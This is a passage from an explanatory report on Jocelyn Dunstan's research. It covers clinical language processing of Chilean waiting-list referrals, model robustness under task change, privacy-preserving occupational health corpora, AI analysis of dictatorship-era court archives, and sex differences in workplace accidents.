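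To continue the pre-training, the team trained each model for five passes over 3,365,476 unlabelled reasons for referral, about 66 million tokens. To fine-tune a model, they added a final layer for the task and trained it on labelled examples, also for five passes. In the third method, a user gives the unchanged model a description of the task in ordinary language, perhaps with a few examples, and the model generates an answer.

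For the first two methods, the team compared three models. It reported that each had 125 million parameters, the numbers a model adjusts during training. The first was trained on web text in a hundred languages, the second on Spanish websites, and the third on Spanish biomedical and clinical text. Because the models were the same size and had similar designs, the comparison mostly shows the benefit of training on text closer to the task. For the third method, the team used 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3, which are general-purpose models.

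The tasks came from the group's earlier work. The first was to determine whether GES guaranteed a patient's care, with 1.7 million referrals for training. The second was to select one of 48 medical specialties, with 3.4 million training referrals. The third was NER with eleven entity types, which had only 7,987 training referrals because people had to mark each one by hand.

The Spanish clinical model did best. After fine-tuning, it reached a macro F1 of 53.79% on specialties and 88.85% on the GES task, where earlier work had reached 80%. Macro F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for each category, so rare specialties count as much as common ones. A model that scored 0.90 on a common specialty and 0.10 on a rare one would have a macro F1 of 0.50, even if nearly every patient belonged to the common one. The specialty score therefore doesn't measure the share of referrals that the model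 classified correctly.

A model could also get a good GES score partly by learning hospital staff's mistakes, because the labels on the dataset's 2.4 million referrals presumably came from their routine decisions, as they did in the group's earlier GES study.

Continuing the pre-training on Chilean referrals improved the results only slightly relative to the computing power it used. The team still recommended it for institutions with complete data. A ministry that already has the necessary computers might reasonably follow that advice, but a hospital that would have to buy them could start with the ready-made clinical model and get results nearly as good.

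Llama scored lower than the fine-tuned models, though the team thought that prompting had potential where no data were available. Dunstan and her co-authors chose Llama so that others could repeat the experiment, and they expected commercial models to do only slightly better. Aracena's thesis similarly found that clinical models outperformed large language models at NER, even when the large models were fine-tuned. Large models have improved a great deal since then, so a hospital choosing a method today would need to repeat the comparisons.

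### When the task changes

The 2025 study compared methods for tasks that stayed the same. But the task can change after a hospital has trained a good model, because guidelines change, new diseases appear and hospitals reorganise their departments. Researchers usually test models without accounting for such changes. In *Clinical-ShiftEval*, Villena, Bravo-Marquez and Dunstan (2026) built a framework for simulating them with real clinical text and measuring how much they harm a model's performance.

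The framework compares two periods. The researchers train a model on the task as it stands in the first period, introduce a controlled change, then test the model on the second period and measure how far its F1 score has fallen. Because they can set the type and size of the change, they can repeat the same test with different ways of adapting the model.

One type of change, which the team calls label-set incompatibility, affects the list of possible answers. The case study assigned referrals to specialties. Suppose a hospital sends all its heart patients to cardiology in the first period and opens a separate clinic for irregular heartbeats in the second. An ordinary classifier can choose only among the labels it had in training, so it will get every referral to the new clinic wrong, however clearly the doctor wrote it.

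In the other type, task definition evolution, the possible answers stay the same but the rule for choosing between them changes. The team used disease prioritisation for this. In a hypothetical example, if the law added glaucoma to the conditions guaranteed under GES, a referral reading "suspected glaucoma" would move from the ordinary list to the priority list even though its wording stayed the same. A model trained under the old rule would wrongly keep assigning it to the ordinary list.

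Villena and his supervisors compared conventional models with two alternatives that needed no new labelled data. In the first, in-context learning, a large language model works from instructions and examples in its prompt, so a user can change the task by rewriting the prompt. The second was a hybrid method. The falls in F1 were:

| Method | New set of labels | New rule |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional trained model | up to 82% | up to 43% |
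| In-context learning | 35% | 10% |
| Hybrid | about 8% | about 8% |

If these are relative falls, a conventional model that scored 0.80 before the labels changed could drop to 0.14. From the same score, a 35% fall would leave 0.52 and an 8% fall would leave 0.74. The conventional model probably does better with a new rule because many referrals keep their old answer. If only glaucoma changes status, what the model learned about cataracts and hernias is still correct.

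The team also tried retraining the model in steps, adding more data from the second period each time. Its performance recovered, but it overtook in-context learning and the hybrid only once it had at least 30% of the second period's data. A hospital could therefore use a hybrid system as soon as a rule changes and return to a trained model once enough new referrals have arrived. The wait might be tolerable for specialties, since the waiting list already records them, but for a new priority rule somebody would have to label the referrals again.

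These results complicate the advice from 2025. A fine-tuned model was the better choice when its training data matched the task, and in-context learning was better when the data no longer matched. The 82% fall was the largest under changes the researchers simulated. It doesn't show how often hospitals face changes that severe, or how much a working system's performance would fall in an average year. The case study also used text from only one country's waiting lists.

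### Cancer reports and missed appointments

Dunstan has also worked on hospital records other than referrals. The university's publication list, *Jocelyn Mariel Dunstan*, includes a 2023 study that used machine learning to predict which patients at a Chilean children's hospital would miss their appointments. In 2024 she published work on detecting mentions of distant metastasis (cancer that has spread to other parts of the body) in Spanish radiology reports. This led to a published exchange with other researchers about the method and its practical use.

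A 2025 article, *Developing and Validating an Automatic Support System for Tumor Coding*, extended her work on clinical coding to cancer, using Spanish pathology reports, which describe what a specialist found in a tissue sample. Coding a tumour is more demanding than giving a referral a general disease code, because cancer registries normally record both where the tumour began and what type of cell it consists of. The term "breast cancer" gives only the site. Identifying the cell type usually depends on the pathologist's description, so these reports are a natural source for an automatic coder.

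### Court records and the dictatorship

Some of Dunstan's recent publications have little to do with clinical text. A 2025 study found that work-related traffic injuries in Santiago were less severe after the city reduced its speed limits. Another paper from that year summarizes a research competition on detecting positive and negative attitudes in online messages relevant to LGBTQ+ people in Latin America. Her most sustained work outside medicine concerns archives from Chile's 1973–1990 dictatorship.

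The collaboration began after Domingo Mery, a computer scientist at the Universidad Católica, heard a podcast interview about who was responsible for Chile's human rights archives, who could see them, and why the country had no complete archive of the repression. He met the interviewee, and they agreed to work together in August 2023, according to NuestramemorIA, the resulting project. Other computer scientists soon joined.

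Dunstan and Mery were among the eight co-authors of an early paper on the subject, *Automatic knowledge-graph creation from historical documents* (Díaz, Dunstan and colleagues, 2024). A knowledge graph stores information as items and the relations between them. For example, one court statement might name the commander of a military unit, while a document in another archive records that the same unit held a certain prisoner. Someone reading either file alone would miss the connection, but a graph links both people to the unit.

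Building such a graph from documents resembles the group's work on referrals. A program has to find the names of people, places and organisations, then recognise when different wordings refer to the same thing, much as the coding system has to match "dm 2" to type 2 diabetes. Mistakes have different consequences here, because merging two officers with the same surname may connect a person to a crime they had nothing to do with. A link in the graph is a reason for an investigator to go back to the documents, not evidence in itself.

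Hugo Rojas, a sociologist of law at the Universidad Alberto Hurtado, worked with Dunstan on the legal side of the problem. In *Archivos fragmentados y tecnologías emergentes*, they proposed digitising records scattered among state bodies and civil organisations, then using language processing and knowledge graphs to look for patterns of conduct and networks of people. They hoped the findings would contribute to ongoing court cases. They also argued that the way people organise records affects what a court or a historian can establish from them, so archives are not neutral.

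Dunstan's 2026 publications include the article *Artificial intelligence, judicial archives, and transitional justice: analysis of the Quiñones Case in Chile*. Transitional justice is the effort to establish the truth about state crimes, punish those responsible and compensate victims after a dictatorship or war. Court files are valuable for this because they bring together testimony and documents about the same events, but their size and poor condition can make them hard to search by hand.

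*Artificial Intelligence in the Service of Chile's Historical Memory*, from the wider NuestramemorIA project, reports that the team reviewed more than 12,000 documents in its first phase and made over 30 positive identifications using facial recognition. It also reports 95% accuracy for a system that answers questions about the case of Orlando Letelier, a former Chilean minister whom agents of the dictatorship killed in Washington in 1976. At that rate, one answer in twenty would be wrong, too many for a court to rely on without checking. The project describes the system as verifiable.

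Colleagues doing related work have also checked their results with people who know the cases. *Inteligencia artificial y reconstrucción histórico-jurídica*, by Fonck and Mery, describes an automated analysis of court files on the Comando Conjunto, one of the dictatorship's intelligence units. The researchers compared the program's findings to interviews with legal experts and others involved in the justice process. As with Dunstan's referrals, which a doctor and students annotated, the reliability of the result depends partly on people who can recognise when the program has misread a document.

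## Privacy, bias and her stated views on AI in health care

Programs that process clinical text learn best from real notes, which contain names, dates, workplaces and other details that can identify patients. Chile's health services had removed patients' identities from the waiting lists before sending them to Dunstan's group. When the group began working with occupational health records, it had to do much of this de-identification itself, finding each identifying detail and removing or replacing it.

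Language models add to the risk because they can memorise parts of their training text. Dunstan, Vakili and colleagues (2024), in *A pseudonymized corpus of occupational health narratives for clinical entity recognition in Spanish*, describe several attacks that exploit this. A membership attack determines whether a particular record was in the training data. If the model was trained on records of patients with a sexually transmitted disease, knowing that a person's record was included reveals their diagnosis. A data extraction attack recovers the exact words of a record, and a record linkage attack connects sensitive information to a particular person.

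### A grant for privacy research

In January 2024 CMM announced that Dunstan had won a grant from Fondecyt Regular, a state programme for individual research projects. Her project, *Privacy-preserving methods for clinical natural language processing in Spanish*, was the only one outside mathematics among the ten CMM projects the programme funded that year. Its goal is to study, create and evaluate methods for using clinical text with large language models while "formally ensuring the protection of sensitive patient data".

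"Formally" sets a high standard. In computer science, a formal privacy guarantee is a mathematical limit on what anyone can learn about one person from a result. The best-known is differential privacy. Take two datasets, *D* and *D′*, that differ only in one patient's record. A training procedure *M* is differentially private if, for every set *S* of possible results,

P(*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*) ≤ e^*ε* · P(*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*)

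When *ε* is small, training is about equally likely to produce a given model with or without the patient's record, so an attacker can learn little about whether the record was there. With *ε* = 0.1, including the record makes any result at most about 11% more likely. The procedure has to add random noise, which usually makes the model less accurate.

CMM's announcement doesn't name the techniques the project would use. The university's record for *A pseudonymized corpus of occupational health narratives* lists the grant, number 1241825, among the paper's funders. That paper uses a more traditional approach, in which people mark the personal details and a program replaces them.

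### Marking what identifies a worker

The group published two such corpora in 2024. *A Privacy-Preserving Corpus for Occupational Health in Spanish* (Aracena, Miranda and colleagues, 2024) describes a corpus built from 2,869 medical and admission reports from an occupational insurer and health provider. Two annotators marked the personal details, a referee settled their disagreements, and the team released the reports with those details masked. Agreement between the annotators, measured in F1, ranged from 0.86 to 0.93 across parts of the corpus.

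The companion paper by Dunstan and colleagues uses 1,787 case histories from the Chilean Safety Association, which provides occupational health care to 52% of Chilean workers. Doctors wrote the histories in 2021 and 2022, mostly after accidents. Two doctoral students marked every text without software suggestions, then spent more than 12 hours with a third student agreeing on a final version. They adapted their guidelines from an earlier Spanish project that used 1,000 fictional cases.

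The students marked 5,460 personal details. Occupations and dates made up 72%. Names, identification numbers, phone numbers and email addresses made up only 227, or about 4%, so a hospital that deleted only those would leave almost all the details in place.

Some of these details are hard even for people to recognise. For example, "works in cleaning" gives an occupation, but "was cleaning" describes an action. Agreement between the two students was 0.95 for full dates, 0.83 for occupations and 0.61 for locations. The corpus contained only two email addresses, and one student's annotations matched neither. Two errors barely change an F1 score over thousands of items, even though a single email address can be enough to identify a patient.

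The team then produced two safe versions of each text. In the masked version, a label such as "Last Name" took the place of the detail. In the other, the team used pseudonyms, which are realistic substitutes:

| Original detail | Substitute |
|---|---|
| Person's name | A common Chilean name, of the same gender where that was clear |
| Industrial mechanic | *técnico* (technician) |
| A particular school, as employer | *un centro educativo* (a centre for education) |
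| A particular hospital | *un hospital* (a hospital) |
| Age | The age shifted by a random number of years |
| Full date | The date shifted by a random number of days |
| National identity number | A random valid number |

The program shifted each mention of an age by a separate random amount, so a patient whose age appears twice may end up with two different ages. This has little effect on a program that looks for diseases, but it would spoil a study of how injuries vary with age.

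To see whether the substitutions damaged the text, the team took an NER model trained on the Waiting List Corpus and ran it on all three versions. Its F1 for diseases was 0.85 on the original, 0.81 on the masked text and 0.83 with pseudonyms. For body parts and medications it scored at least 0.93 on every version. Masking may do slightly more harm than pseudonyms because the labels look unlike anything in the model's training text, but the team ran only one model and couldn't test whether the differences were significant. All the scores are probably too high because the doctor prepared the reference annotations by correcting the same model's output, and any mistake she overlooked counted as correct.

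Aracena and his co-authors tested a model on a task closer to an insurer's daily work, classifying reports by whether the insurance covered the case. The model did about as well with de-identified reports as with the originals. Removing workers' names shouldn't make it harder to decide whether an injury happened at work, but removing occupations and dates might have.

The same team compared how well different programs found the personal details. Fine-tuned models reached an F1 of 0.911 and GPT-3.5 reached 0.720. If precision and recall were equal, the fine-tuned models would miss about 9 details in 100 and GPT-3.5 would miss 28. GPT-3.5 is now several generations old, so its score can't be used to judge current models. In 2025 Dunstan and colleagues found that fine-tuned models still beat the newer Llama 3 on clinical tasks other than finding personal details. Researchers who want to repeat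 the comparison now also have the anonymised records that Lima-López, Farré-Maduell and colleagues (2025) released in *A textual dataset of de-identified health records in Spanish and Catalan*. The records were written at a Barcelona hospital over two years of the COVID-19 pandemic.

A hospital may have reason to prefer a small fine-tuned model, regardless of how the models score, because it can run on the hospital's own computer. To have a company's online model remove patients' names, the hospital must first send those names to the company.

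### What remains after the names are gone

Removing every marked detail would still not make a case history anonymous. Dunstan and colleagues point out that age, occupation and home area may together be enough to identify someone. The description of the accident could also identify the patient. In the paper's example, a man with a history of a benign bone tumour hurts his ankle on a step as he leaves home to catch the company's transport. A colleague who remembered the fall could recognise him despite a pseudonym and learn about the tumour.

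Pseudonyms offer some protection when a program misses a real surname, because a reader can't easily tell it from the invented ones. In a masked text, the missed name stands out among the labels. But neither masking nor pseudonyms stops a model from memorising the rest of the note or gives the kind of mathematical guarantee sought in the grant proposal.

A Chilean law in force since 2012 gives people the right to choose whether to take part in research. According to the paper, many countries interpret such rules as allowing researchers to use records without consent if they can't identify the patients, since they then have no way to ask them. This argument depends on how well the records are de-identified. The group published its guidelines and code but shares the annotated corpus on request, which gives it some control over who reads the texts. It was also starting work on synthetic text,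 in case the rules became stricter.

### Accidents among men and women

The corpus paper also set out plans to code how accidents happen and to study gender, heat and possible bias in machine learning models. The work on gender appeared the following year in *Sex differences in work-related accidents* (Dunstan Escudero, Campaña Herrera and colleagues, 2025), which analysed 350,000 admission reports from Chile's largest occupational health provider. Most evidence on the subject came from richer countries.

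The reports described jobs and accidents in free text, so the team had to standardise both before it could count them. Ladrón de Guevara, Campaña and Santiago-Paz, engineering students working under Dunstan and Daniela Moyano, of the university's School of Design, explain the method in *Extracting workplace accident data with AI and gender perspective*. The students used word embeddings and a large language model to group similar job titles, such as "educator" and "teacher", then matched each job to the closest category in an official classification. They used OpenAI's models to identify the type of accident in each report, and the team checked the extraction against human experts' annotations.

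| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Share of accidents | 57.3% | 42.7% |
| Most common occupation | Operator | Cleaning work |
| Most common form of accident | Contact with sharp objects | Fall on the same level |

The shares don't show whether men or women face more danger, because that depends on how many of each the provider covers. If men were half of the covered workers, their accident rate would be 34% higher than women's. If men were 60%, women's rate would be about 12% higher than men's. Differences in hours worked would also change the comparison.

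The most common accidents don't show an effect of sex in itself either. Cleaners work on wet floors, and many operators work with tools and machinery, so the contrast between men and women may come largely from who does which job. Comparing men and women in the same occupation would help separate the effects of sex and job. An insurer can still use the simple pattern to plan prevention. If many of the women it treats are cleaners who have slipped, it can address floors and shoes first.

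The data also leave out people without this kind of insurance. Ladrón de Guevara and colleagues wrote that the team planned to work with social scientists on workers without formal contracts and people in unpaid work, particularly caregiving, where 86% of the workforce is female. Better language processing can't fill that gap, because no insurer has written reports about these workers' accidents.

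### Risks of AI in diagnosis

From September 2023 to January 2025, Dunstan worked on a project about AI applications in Chilean health care with Gabriela Arriagada Bruneau, a philosopher at the Universidad Católica, and Claudia López, a computer scientist at the Universidad Técnica Federico Santa María. A programme on gender in higher education funded the project. According to Arriagada Bruneau's CV, it aimed to identify possible risks and harms from applications that help people make diagnoses. The project emphasised failings in transparency, justice, privacy and responsibility.

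The CV doesn't describe the project's method and lists no publications with Dunstan. Arriagada Bruneau and López published a 2025 article with A. Davidoff on a "bias network approach", meant to encourage AI developers to reflect on ethics. It shares its name with Arriagada Bruneau's doctoral thesis, so it shouldn't be taken as the health project's findings. López's ANID profile, *Claudia Andrea López Moncada*, describes a similar interest in how developers can make ethics part of their work.

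Dunstan's earlier program for checking referrals shows how the four principles could apply in practice, though it doesn't make diagnoses. Transparency would mean that a nurse could see why the program flagged a patient. The program missed many cataract referrals, which is a problem of justice because cataracts mostly affect older people. Privacy concerns the millions of referrals used in its training. Responsibility means that someone has to answer for a patient whom both the nurse and the program leave on the slower list.

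### Dunstan's public statements

In a November 2023 interview with the Center for Mathematical Modeling, Dunstan said that if the government knew which diseases appeared in referrals, it could use the information "to make statistics, campaigns, telemedicine and a lot of other things".

At the same event, María Cecilia Hidalgo, president of the Chilean Academy of Sciences, said that Dunstan was trying to use AI to make health diagnoses. Dunstan described her work more modestly: she said her programs find and code diseases that a doctor has already written down.

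*Pre-trained language models in Spanish for health insurance coverage* (Aracena, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2023), which Dunstan wrote with three others, describes models trained to estimate the probability that occupational insurance would not cover a case. The team supported "clinical support systems that simplify human labor but do not replace it". This is the team's position, not a personal statement by Dunstan. The application tests that position, because a person who receives a report labelled as likely to fall outside the coverage may read it less openly.

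In their 2024 corpus paper, Dunstan and her eight co-authors noted that many people consider the European Union's data protection law the world's strongest, but they criticised it for not giving clear instructions on handling health information. For their own guidelines they drew heavily on the American rules, which list 18 classes of detail to remove. They called masking or replacing personal details "a must" in the era of large language models. These remarks are about protecting data, not about how a government should approve or supervise AI in hospitals.

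Dunstan also wrote an introduction to data science for general readers, the 134-page *Una mirada a la era de los datos* ("A look at the era of data", 2022), with Alejandro Maass and Felipe Tobar, who were her colleagues at the Universidad de Chile. According to its abstract, the book begins with what data are and how people collect them, then moves on to visualisation and interpretation. It also covers machine learning and the main difficulties of language processing. AC3E, an engineering research centre where Tobar works, described it as a book for non-experts that maintains the scientific rigour of data analysis.

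Dunstan said in the November 2023 interview that the book was one of several small achievements that encouraged her to apply again for the Adelina Gutiérrez prize. She thought that women in particular have trouble recognising all their own work because they don't want to seem self-congratulatory, and that they sometimes need the confidence to put themselves forward. She said a man who has never been the only man in a meeting or in a class he taught might wonder why visibility matters so much. Where there are so few women, she said, "this kind of visibilization is critical" because it gives them support to continue and a line on a CV that can lead to a better job.
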